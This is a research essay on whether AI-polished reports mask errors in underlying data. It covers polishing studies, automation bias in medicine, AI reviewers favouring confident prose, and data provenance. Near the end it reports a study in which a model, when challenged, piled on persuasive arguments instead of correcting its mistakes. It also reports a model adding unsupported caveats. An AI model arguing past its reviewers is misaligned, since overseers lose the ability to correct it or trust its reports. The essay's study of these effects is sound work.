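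To detect AI use, the researchers compared word frequencies in abstracts. They used abstracts from before 2023 as samples of human writing and GPT-3.5's rewrites of the same abstracts as samples of AI writing. They counted a later paper as AI-assisted if the wording of its abstract was close enough to the model's. They measured writing complexity with a standard readability formula, which rates text with longer sentences and words as more complex. They judged quality by whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024.

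More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The researchers found the same reversal for promotional language. They also found it in 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, where they could use reviewers' scores instead of publication.

A preprint posted in May 2024 had hardly any time to get published by June, and the conference data help with this problem. But the study is observational, so the people who chose to use AI may already have differed from the rest. Kusumegi and colleagues also acknowledge that their detector misses authors who heavily edit a model's text. The AI-assisted group may therefore contain an unusually large share of authors who edited very little, and their carelessness could explain both the elaborate prose and the weak research.

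Complexity is also different from polish. A good management report has short sentences and ordinary words, so it would score low on complexity even if a model had polished it heavily. And the models were from 2023 and early 2024.

Most important for masking, the study measured quality by the decisions of expert readers. If elaborate AI prose had fooled peer reviewers, it should have raised a paper's chances. Reviewers apparently saw past it, or recognised the style and disliked it. The reversal is good evidence that complex prose no longer helps readers find strong papers quickly, but not that it deceived people who read the papers closely. Close reading may become rarer, though, because there are more papers to review. After adopting AI, authors posted 36% to 60% more papers than comparable authors who had not, depending on the repository.

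### What polishing removes from a message

Kusumegi and colleagues examined only finished papers. In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (November 2026), Chen and Chen compared texts before and after polishing. They used 33,841 texts, mostly tweets and online comments, that people had already rated for qualities such as hostility or distress. They asked four small open-weight models to polish each text and keep its meaning. As a control, they used software to translate every text into German and back, which rewords it without trying to improve it.

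A separate model, trained on the human ratings, then judged the original and polished versions. The table shows how closely its judgements of the polished text matched the human ratings, as a percentage of the match for the original text. A figure above 100 means the match was slightly closer after polishing.

| Quality | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B | Translation and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility | 42 | 94 | 92 |
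| Politeness | 67 | 97 | 89 |
| Distress | 86 | 101 | 98 |
| Strength of emotion | 93 | 98 | 93 |
| Topic | 98 | 99 | 98 |

Llama changed 36% of the words or parts of words in a typical message, translation changed 21%, and Qwen3-14B changed 10%. Across all the models and instructions tested, each additional 10% of changed text reduced the hostility signal by 9.7 points and the topic signal by less than one point. The rewrites mostly removed things people would expect an editor to remove. Llama deleted swear words from 82% of the messages that had them, and repeated punctuation from 84%.

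Knowing that messages had been polished did little to help models detect the original hostility. When Chen and Chen retrained the judging model on polished messages, it recovered 39% of the hostility signal that Llama's polishing had removed. A general language model recovered 6% when it was told that an AI had polished the messages and asked to judge what the original writers felt. Llama had turned mild and hostile comments into nearly the same text, which left little to recover. The study tested only models, and people might do better or worse.

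An analyst may express doubt about data through the same features that the polishers removed, although hostility itself is unrelated to data quality. One analyst might write "North clinic's numbers are garbage AGAIN!!" and another "might be worth a second look at North clinic's numbers". A polisher could turn both into "North clinic's figures may require further review." The manager would still know which clinic to ask about, but not that one analyst considered its figures useless. A plain statement such as "North clinic sent no data for March" would probably survive polishing, since topics came through almost intact, although a later summary might drop it. The loss also depends heavily on the model, as Qwen3-14B's results show. If a model takes its figures straight from the database, there is no analyst's reaction to preserve.

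A reader who knows more than the text contains can restore doubt that the text leaves out. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compares AI drafts of medical notes with the versions that clinicians finalised. Clinicians replaced wording that expressed doubt or certainty in 6,568 sections, making 52% of those more uncertain and 38% more certain. They had spoken to the patient and could tell when a draft expressed too much certainty. But they made no such change in about 90% of the 62,811 sections. A manager reading a report on missed appointments has no comparable knowledge.

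### When another model checks the report

Organisations may try to replace the lost human attention with a second model to review the first one's report. Polish seems to influence AI reviewers too. In *LLM-REval*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite human-written research papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping their content, including the results. After the model polished 40% of the text, the average score from AI reviewers rose from 5.69 to 5.94 out of 10, just below the 6 needed for acceptance in the simulation.

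A quarter of a point is a small gain, and some of it may reflect clearer explanations. But in a separate test, Li and colleagues asked human judges to compare papers written entirely by AI with papers written by people, using the 15 pairs in which AI reviewers had most strongly favoured the AI paper. The judges preferred the human paper in 56.7% of their verdicts and the AI paper in 33.3%. Because these pairs were the most extreme, the disagreement would probably have been smaller on typical ones.

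Confident wording had a more consistent effect. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers in both a confident and a tentative style, instructing it not to change the science. All six AI reviewers favoured the confident versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the tentative one higher for 6%. The tentative versions were rather extreme, with about nine times as many hedging words as the originals. Even so, an organisation that uses a model to check its reports could reward those that express the least doubt.

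That result seems to conflict with *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which found that AI reviewers reward caveats. The researchers asked 12 models to revise paragraphs from computer-science papers to hold up under peer review. For every 100 words in paragraphs about results, GPT-6-astra added about 1.3 qualifications that the supplied text did not support, compared with 0.04 in the human originals. Claude and DeepSeek models added almost none, and no model added them when asked only to polish the text. When the researchers deleted just these qualifications from paragraphs that four models had revised to answer a reviewer's likely concerns, AI reviewers lowered the overall score by an average of 0.82 out of 10.

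Perhaps AI reviewers like explicit statements of a claim's limits and dislike a hesitant tone. Caveats are also becoming easy to produce. A caveat used to suggest that somebody had found a problem, but a model can now add one without finding anything. Two doctoral students checked 60 of the qualifications GPT-6-astra added against the full papers, and both judged 36 redundant and 16 warranted. The model's other changes were more useful, since most of the claims it withdrew were overstated or went beyond the evidence.

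### Human reports that hid weak data

This may give too flattering a picture of human work. Long before language models, the economist Charles Manski complained of "incredible certitude", his name for exact predictions and estimates that rest on weak assumptions and limited data. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) summarises his argument that economic policy analysts routinely give a single number for a policy's effect and rarely say how uncertain it is. The practices he lists include treating a prediction as true because everybody accepts it, drawing conclusions from faulty logic, and exaggerated reporting in the media. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) finds the same habits in American debate about climate change.

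Manski also explained why analysts do this. He wrote in 1995 that the public "rewards those who offer simple analyses leading to unequivocal policy recommendations". A consultant who sells a staffing review faces the same incentive, with or without AI. Human writers also exaggerate other people's findings. Belem and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that writers inflate about 30% of scientific findings when moving them from one medium to another.

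The calculations behind human reports have often been wrong too. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) combined intensive inspections of 85 spreadsheets and found errors in 94% of them. Commercial auditors did most of these inspections between 1995 and 2001. In 14 laboratory studies with 967 participants, people made mistakes in an average of 3.9% of cells.

Small rates per cell add up. *Correctness is not enough* (2008) gives the chance that a spreadsheet contains at least one error as

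1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the share of distinct formulas that are wrong and n is how many distinct formulas there are. If 1% are wrong, a spreadsheet with 100 formulas has a 63% chance of containing an error. The expression assumes that errors occur independently, but people who misunderstand something often repeat the mistake.

The 94% figure calls for caution. *Correctness is not enough* warns that studies define a significant error differently and that auditors may pick spreadsheets they already suspect. Error rates also depend on how the audits are done. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) reports errors in only 24% of 367 spreadsheets across seven field audits, but in at least 86% in the most recent audits, which generally used better methods. None of these figures estimates how many reports reached a wrong conclusion.

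Powell and colleagues corrected each error with the spreadsheet's developer and recorded how much the result changed. They confirmed 117 errors in 16 of the 25 spreadsheets they audited. Correcting 47 of them changed nothing, often because a formula pointed to the wrong cell but that cell happened to hold the right value. Correcting the other 70 changed a result, in four cases by more than 100%. The largest error was over $100 million, in a spreadsheet that its developer had volunteered for the audit and was supposed to understand well. Powell and colleagues do not name the organisation or say whether anybody had acted on the incorrect figure. A reader who saw only that figure would have had no more reason to doubt it in a report written by a person than in one written by a model.

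They also found that most spreadsheets did not document where their data came from, and that even the developers would have struggled to check it. So a reader may find a bad formula in human working papers and still miss an error in the source data.

### Untidy work can be sound

Rough work can also make readers suspect errors that aren't there. Powell and colleagues' auditors identified 381 possible problems, but after they talked to the developers, only 117 (31%) turned out to be errors. The rest were bad habits or not problems at all. Some developers already knew that a formula "wasn't quite right" and had kept it because it gave the right answer. A manager glancing at an untidy printout will probably be wrong more often than these experienced auditors, who had the spreadsheets open.

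Rough language is an even less reliable guide. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite an experiment by Politzer-Ahles and colleagues (2020), which found preliminary evidence that people rate the same scientific content lower when the English seems non-native. A reader who takes awkward sentences for careless analysis will distrust the wrong people. Polishing removes useful cues, but it also removes this misleading one, which helps analysts working in a second language. In the preprint study, biologists with Asian names at Asian institutions had the largest increase in output after adopting AI, at 89%.

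### The right comparison

Whether AI hides more than people did depends on what a reader would otherwise have received. A minister who saw only the final version of a consultant's report never saw the blank cells and marginal notes, because the consultant had removed them. If a model writes that final version from the same figures and keeps the same caveats, the minister may lose very little. Readers of the Wellington staffing report could not see the staff list, so they would have been no more likely to find its double count if a person had written the whole report.

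The loss is greater for people who used to see the work in progress. A hospital manager who asked an analyst for the missed-appointment rate might once have received a spreadsheet and an email complaining about North clinic's export. If the manager now asks a model connected to the booking system, perhaps nobody will look at that export.

In the original example for the chain formula, every 1,000 figures contained 168 unflagged errors. Readers caught 25% of them, so 126 went unnoticed. Suppose that people who see the working papers would catch 50%, leaving 84. Replacing the finished human report with an equally tidy AI report would then leave the number of unnoticed errors at 126, while replacing the working papers with it would add 42 per 1,000 figures. If the analyst's complaints and queries are also missing, f falls and the increase is larger.

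The evidence that rough work reveals errors and polished text hides them is indirect. It comes from studies of job applications, preprints, online comments and old spreadsheets, none of which gave readers the same faulty records in different forms. A direct test would give one group of readers an analyst's working papers, a second group the same analyst's finished report, and a third group a model's report, all based on the same data. If readers of the two reports missed equally many errors and readers of the working papers missed fewer, the cause would be the tidying, whether a person or a model did it.

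## Why reviewers miss errors in AI-written reports

Organisations usually have someone check a model-written report before anyone acts on it. In the chain formula, c is this reviewer's chance of catching an unflagged error. Reviewers can do this well under good conditions. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an experiment in which Gertz and colleagues planted errors in 200 radiology reports, including omissions, insertions and left-right confusions. Senior radiologists found 89.3% of the errors, while attending radiologists and trainees found 80.0%.

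Those radiologists knew they were looking for errors, and a proofreader can notice "left" in one line and "right" in the next without checking another source. But a manager reading a report about missed appointments is trying to make a decision, and may assume that the AI got the numbers right.

### Two forms of automation bias

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice from a machine, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. A manager who plans staffing around a wrong rate of missed appointments in a report makes an error of commission. The manager makes an error of omission if the report never mentions that one clinic sent no data and the manager doesn't ask.

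Research on automation bias began in aviation. In a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (*Automation Bias*, 1998), pilots shut down a working engine after a false fire warning, although their other instruments showed nothing wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (*Does automation bias decision-making?*, 1999) found that, in a simpler monitoring task, participants with a mostly reliable automated aid missed more events than those who watched the gauges without one. Skitka and colleagues, quoted in *Black Box Warning*, thought that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to think hard about what they have. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), attributed the bias to how people divide their attention.

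Some of the largest effects appear in studies of medical imaging. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category they believed came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were always right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI markings, some of which labeled a harmless feature as an aneurysm.

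| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Scans rated normal, no AI | Same scans rated normal, false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Each figure for the brain scans comes from only 30 readings. Experience helped in both experiments, but even very experienced radiologists rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

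These suggestions were only a category or a mark on a scan, yet they swayed the readers, so automation bias doesn't depend on good writing. People might accept the figures in a clumsy AI report as readily as those in a fluent one.

Other experiments have found much less bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) defined automation bias as following incorrect advice, and found it at a rate of 9.0% among the American public and 3.9% among cadets at the US Military Academy. The experiment gave participants no opportunity to make errors of omission. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found none used experts doing tasks from their own work, while several of the other nine paid online workers to judge matters they knew nothing about, so people seem to check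 more when they have a reason to.

### Professionals who reviewed planted errors

Written advice resembles a management report more closely than a mark on a scan does. Several American health systems now give clinicians AI-drafted replies to patients. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of these drafts. In one simulation, about 7% of GPT-4's drafts for cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death. In a live pilot, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI drafts, also found that clinicians nearly always had to edit them.

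So clinicians do edit the drafts before sending them. But they may have been shortening the draft or changing its tone, and a clinician can rewrite the greeting and still leave a wrong dose in place. These studies mostly measured draft quality and how often clinicians used the drafts, so they do not give a value for c.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and the usual medical references. The 22 physicians in the control group got the model's unmodified recommendations, while the other 22 got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

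Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% in the control group and 73.3% in the group with the planted errors. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of the control group's cases and 76.1% of the other group's.

Only half of the second group's cases contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other half, the planted errors lowered the share of correct diagnoses in the affected cases from 90.5% to about 62%. Physicians would then still have diagnosed most of the affected cases correctly. The trial doesn't show how many of them noticed the error, because some may have avoided it by not opening the recommendation.

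The trial also leaves open whether bad advice was worse than none, because the control group had good advice from the same model. Two other experiments suggest it can be. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 medical students to see misleading AI explanations, correct ones or none. The misleading explanations lowered accuracy, and the correct ones did not significantly raise it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice also lowered accuracy below its level without AI, although correct advice helped a great deal.

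In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to agree with the AI. The change corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in the other 38. The study reports those 38 cases as an automation bias rate of about 7%. This rate understates the risk from a single wrong suggestion, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert. Time pressure left the rate unchanged but made the experts' errors larger.

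Auditors and accountants would be the most relevant reviewers for institutional data, but research on them mainly concerns trust. Gies Business (2026) reports two experiments on auditors who received AI-supported advice from specialists. Auditors who felt that AI threatened the value of their skills tended to discount this advice even when it was good. *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?* (Holmstrom and Peters) proposes two experiments on whether automation makes auditors less motivated and lowers the quality of their later judgements.

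### The effect of an AI label

If people trust machines more than colleagues, they could miss errors in an AI-written report that they would catch in an identical human one. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise and a grade of 5 out of 10, attributed at random to a colleague or to an AI system. The work deserved an 8 in one version and a 2 in the other. A checklist beside the exercise marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so the teachers could easily work out the right grade.

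The researchers measured how far each teacher's own grade was from the deserved one. When the suggested grade was too low, the average distance was 1.4 points with the colleague's label and 1.6 with the AI label. After adjustment, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the distance with the colleague's label. When the suggested grade was too high, the distances were 1.9 and 1.8 points, and the label made no significant difference.

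A teacher who left the overly harsh grade of 5 unchanged would have been 3 points off. If all the teachers' grades fell between the suggested grade and the deserved one, they corrected a little over half of the error when they thought a colleague had made it and a little under half when they thought AI had. Both groups left much of an obvious error in place, which was a larger problem than the difference between them. Low stakes may partly explain this, since the reward for finishing the survey was a €0.50 donation to charity.

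Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the label's effect to a belief that the AI was competent, but this explanation is doubtful because they also report that teachers rated AI graders as less able than human ones. The effect appeared mainly among younger teachers, those with higher degrees and those confident with technology, although the uncertainty ranges for some of these groups overlap. Familiarity with AI also mattered in a study of financial managers, according to the Wisconsin School of Business. The managers negotiated a patent's value with an auditor whose evidence came from either an AI system or a person. At companies that used AI, managers accepted values nearly 20% closer to the auditor's recommendation when the evidence came from AI.

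Other experiments point in different directions. Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians advice that people had written, but labelled some of it as AI output. As *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts, wrong advice harmed accuracy about equally under both labels. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second radiologist reviewed a first opinion from either AI or a colleague. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it came from AI. (Overall accuracy was still lower with AI, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms.)

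The label alone therefore does not reliably cause reviewers to miss errors. It may matter even less in offices, where readers often do not know whether a model wrote the text.

### Why easy reading can seem like truth

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in information, and people sometimes treat that ease as a sign of truth. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed participants statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. Participants judged the hard-to-read statements true about half the time, as if guessing, and the easy ones more often. Repeating a statement also makes it seem truer, perhaps because people take it in more easily the second time. Dechêne and colleagues (2010) confirmed the repetition effect in *The Truth About the Truth*, a statistical review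 of many studies.

Hard-to-read type does not seem to make people reason more carefully. One well-known experiment suggested that it did, but in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no benefit. An organisation is therefore unlikely to get better reviews by making its reports harder to read.

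Fluency can explain missed errors in AI reports only if AI text is easier to read, and the evidence on this is mixed. Participants in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) found the AI text more readable than the human one in about 70% of pairs. They also tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one, which would make it hard for them to read AI text with extra suspicion. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) compared 496 human articles with AI rewrites. The rewrites were shorter, and their predicted reading time was slightly lower in total but higher per word. The predictions came from a model trained on eye-tracking data and need confirming with real readers.

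Readers rely on how easily a claim reads when they have little else to judge it by, as when most people are asked about a town in Chile. A hospital manager who remembers last year's rate of missed appointments would doubt a figure three times as high, however smoothly it read. Fluency should therefore matter most for plausible figures that the manager cannot compare with anything, such as a count that is 3% too high because of duplicates.

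*Augmentation or erosion?* raises the possibility that fluent, confident language worsens automation bias, but reports that no study it found had tested this directly.

### An experiment on polish itself

Atlassian, which sells software for office teams, including AI writing tools, came closest to testing masking. It asked 903 office workers to review a proposal for reducing the number of requests to an IT help desk. The proposal was to build a self-help website, but it included no plan for directing employees there and measured success by visits to the website instead of by the fall in requests. Atlassian randomly gave each reviewer one of three versions: an unpolished draft, a version polished by AI, or the polished version with an "Early Draft" label and a request for feedback.

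Reviewers of the polished version were 22% less likely to notice the first flaw and 15% less likely to notice the second. They were also 18% less willing to give feedback. The label and the request almost entirely removed these effects.

Processing fluency can't easily explain the result, because the polished version was harder to read. Reviewers spent 62% more time on it and read it 31% more slowly, which implies that it was also longer. Atlassian's description of polishing includes adding formatting and replacing plain words with business language. Polish did make the draft seem more finished. Of those who read the polished version without a label, 37% rated it as highly finalised, about two and a half times the share for the rough draft. Among those who read the same prose with a label, the share was 21%. But these reviewers also saw an explicit request for criticism, which may explain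 much of the drop.

If c fell by 22% in the original example for the chain formula, from 0.25 to 0.195, the number of unnoticed errors per 1,000 figures would rise from 126 to about 135. That is a real but fairly small increase, and the effect on reports about data could be larger or smaller. Both flaws were weaknesses in a plan that a reader could find by thinking about the page, which would not reveal a duplicate employee.

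There are other reasons to treat Atlassian's results with caution. Atlassian tested a single document, reported only relative changes, not actual detection rates, and used a language model to classify the reviewers' answers. Its advice to polish a draft and then label it as early also suits a company that sells AI writing tools. Managers and people over 45 showed no meaningful drop in detection. This is encouraging because managers act on most institutional reports, but other readers may be less alert, and a final report to a minister cannot carry an "Early Draft" label to prompt them to look more closely.

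People also seem to check less when AI gives them a finished product. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with its model Claude. In the 12.3% of conversations that produced something like a document or code, users were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context and 3.7 points less likely to check facts. Anthropic notes that these users may have checked the result outside the conversation or had tasks in which precision mattered less.

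### How to test masking on flawed data

Nobody appears to have directly tested, in published work, whether fluent writing masks errors in the underlying data. Researchers could have an analyst and a model each write a report from the same payroll list, in which some employees appear twice, and randomly label copies of each report as human-written or AI-written. Comparing the four versions would separate the effect of the writing from that of the label.

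Each reader would see one version and use it to make a decision, such as how many jobs to cut. The researchers would wait until afterwards to ask whether any figure needed checking, because asking earlier would turn the readers into proofreaders. Some readers would get reports based on correct records, so that the researchers could count false alarms. All readers would need a way to find the error, such as access to the staff list. Without one, c would be close to zero in every group, and polish would wrongly appear to make no difference.

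The number of readers a study needs depends on the size of the effect. If 50% of people catch an error in rough working papers and 25% catch it in a report, the study would need about 58 readers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If polished writing lowers detection only from 25% to 20%, it would need about 1,100 in each group. A trial with 44 professionals can show that bad advice does harm, but it would almost certainly miss an effect of writing style that small.

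### Whether stating uncertainty helps

By default, a model's explanations tend to make readers too trusting. Explanations that conveyed the model's confidence could help readers know when to look more closely. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people who read a model's usual explanations overestimated how often its answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people became better at judging which answers to trust.

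The wording of a hedge can affect how readily people accept an AI's answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim et al., 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the system expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and answered more accurately, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Official reports are nearly always impersonal, so their hedges may do less to make readers cautious than their authors expect.

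In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces public trust, as officials sometimes fear. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range. A hospital can therefore probably publish "between 18% and 28%" without losing much of its readers' trust. However, the experiments measured trust, and readers who trust the hospital don't necessarily check its figures.

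General warnings seem to have little effect. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even after being told the system was unreliable. Warnings about a particular case have worked better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Some physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT is on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was an average from three models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

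Confidence ratings can also direct reviewers' attention away from errors. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. That saves time if confident predictions are usually right. But a model's confidence in a staff count can depend only on the records it has, and if employees appear twice in a clean-looking list, the model may give a wrong count a high confidence rating. Suppose a report marks 80 of its figures as high confidence and 20 as low, and the reviewer checks only the 20. The reviewer is then less likely to find an error caused by the duplicates than if the report had no ratings. Asking three other models for a rating, as Qazi and colleagues did, would not help much if they all received the same list.

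Some readers may ignore the ratings. Researchers who studied AI in accounting, quoted by CFO Dive, warned that less experienced accountants may rely on it "even when its confidence is low".

### What makes reviewers more careful, and what it costs

One remedy is what psychologists call a cognitive forcing function, an obstacle that makes people think before they accept an answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on AI when they have to make their own decision before seeing its recommendation. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* worked in this order, which may be one reason they gave up few correct judgements. A manager could similarly write down roughly how many staff a department has before opening the report. The manager would then notice a count that was far too high, but would still miss a double count of 3%.

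Making checks easier also helps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. Explanations can increase reliance on AI, but *Trusting the Tool* notes that they reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than doing the task from scratch. Placing a source beside each figure could therefore help reviewers catch wrong calculations and lost caveats, though not errors in the source itself.

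Reviewers may instead question the model that wrote the report, but this can backfire. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Harvard study in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The model produced more arguments for its answer instead of correcting the mistakes, a behavior the study called "persuasion bombing". An independent recalculation is safer because its result does not depend on how persuasive the model is.

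There is also some evidence that accountability reduces errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, told some participants that they would be held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Those participants made fewer errors of both kinds. Asking a reviewer to sign off a report might work the same way, if the signature makes them accountable for the figures and not just for meeting the deadline.

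Checking AI drafts takes time, which AI was supposed to save. *For the record*, a review of AI in medical note-taking, reports that clinicians' checks cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In a separate simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft, which would add up to an hour and a half a day for a doctor with 20 patients. AI drafts of replies to patient messages save about 20 seconds each, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, but reviewing them might cancel out that saving.

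FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny* reports that, in a survey by Workiva, 84% of executives were at least somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI output that goes into annual reports without human review. Yet 26% said that internal audits had found AI errors that had reached investors, other outsiders or the board. The survey does not show how many errors there were or how serious they were, and Workiva, which sells software for corporate reporting, benefits from concern about them.

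The time needed for a thorough review depends mostly on how long it takes to check one figure. If a reviewer needs five minutes to trace a number back to the payroll, checking a report with 100 figures takes more than eight hours, perhaps longer than an analyst would have needed to write it. At 30 seconds per figure, the same review takes 50 minutes.

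## Tracing a figure back to its source records

A reader can trace a figure back to the payroll in 30 seconds only if there is a record of which rows it came from. Data lineage, also called provenance, is the record of which sources and operations produced a figure. A database can keep this record automatically, down to the individual row.

### Where, why and how

Suppose a small council team has the staff list below. E2 leads the team and is covering for a manager who has left, so the list includes E2 twice. The tags are just names for the rows.

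| Tag | Employee | Position | Full-time equivalent (FTE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | E1 | Analyst | 1.0 |
| b | E2 | Team leader | 1.0 |
| c | E2 | Manager | 1.0 |
| d | E3 | Clerk | 0.5 |

*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of provenance for a query result. Where-provenance is the place the query copied a value from. If a report lists the team's positions, the word "Analyst" comes from the position cell in row a. Why-provenance is the source data that influenced whether a result appears at all. In a list of employees, E2 appears because of row b or row c, and either would be enough. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) uses the term "witness" for a set of rows that is sufficient for a result. E2 has two witnesses, so deleting row c would not remove it from the list.

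How-provenance, which Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, introduced, also records the way the rows combine. It adds the tags of rows that are alternatives and multiplies the tags of rows that the query uses together. Suppose an analyst joins the staff list to a register of building passes, where E2 has a single row with the tag x. The how-provenance of E2 in the joined table is

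b·x + c·x

Replacing each tag with 1, meaning one copy of that row, gives 2, so the joined table contains E2 twice, although the pass register contains it only once. Setting c to 0 brings the count back to 1.

A plain list of the rows that contributed to a result doesn't show whether the result needs all of them. Green and colleagues give an example in which rows r and s both contribute to two results, but one result follows from s alone and the other always needs r. Someone who distrusts r should doubt only the result that needs it, but both results have the same list.

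Where-provenance can also depend on how the query is written. If a query matches payroll records to the personnel register by employee name, the name's where-provenance is whichever table the programmer chose to copy it from. Cheney and colleagues show that two queries differing only in this choice always return the same answer but give it a different where-provenance. A reviewer who followed the link to payroll might never learn that the query also used the personnel register.

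### A total made of tagged values

A headcount has no where-provenance of this kind, because no cell in the list contains it. One could store the total for every combination of present and deleted rows, but four rows already have 16 combinations, and 30 rows have more than a billion. Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011), in *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*, avoided this by attaching the tags to the values inside the total. For the council team, the total is

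a⊗1.0 + b⊗1.0 + c⊗1.0 + d⊗0.5

The symbol ⊗ links a tag to its value and works like multiplication once the tag has a number. With every tag set to 1, the total is 3.5 FTE. E2 has only one full-time job, so c should be 0, which lowers the total to 2.5 FTE. Anyone who has the expression can make this correction without access to the payroll system. The expression has one term for each row, so it stays manageable for a long list.

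Later steps may depend on the total. Suppose the council gives an administrator to every team with at least 3 FTE. This team qualifies if c is 1 and doesn't if c is 0. In such cases, Amsterdamer and colleagues keep the comparison itself in the record until somebody gives the tags values, so the record still shows that the decision depends on the duplicate.

Tags can carry other information too. In one of their examples, the tags are security levels, so a result that needs both a public row and a secret row is itself secret. A council could use reliability grades instead. Suppose payroll payments confirm rows a and b, which get a strong grade. Row c gets a weak grade because no payment matches it, and so does row d because nobody has confirmed the clerk's hours for three years. The share of the total that rests on weak rows is

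(1.0 + 0.5) / 3.5 = 43%

The total could fall by at most 43% if the weak rows turned out to be worthless. This doesn't mean that the total is 43% too high, or that it has a 43% chance of being wrong. Deleting the duplicate removes 1.0 FTE and leaves 2.5, of which 0.5 (20%) still rests on the clerk's unconfirmed hours.

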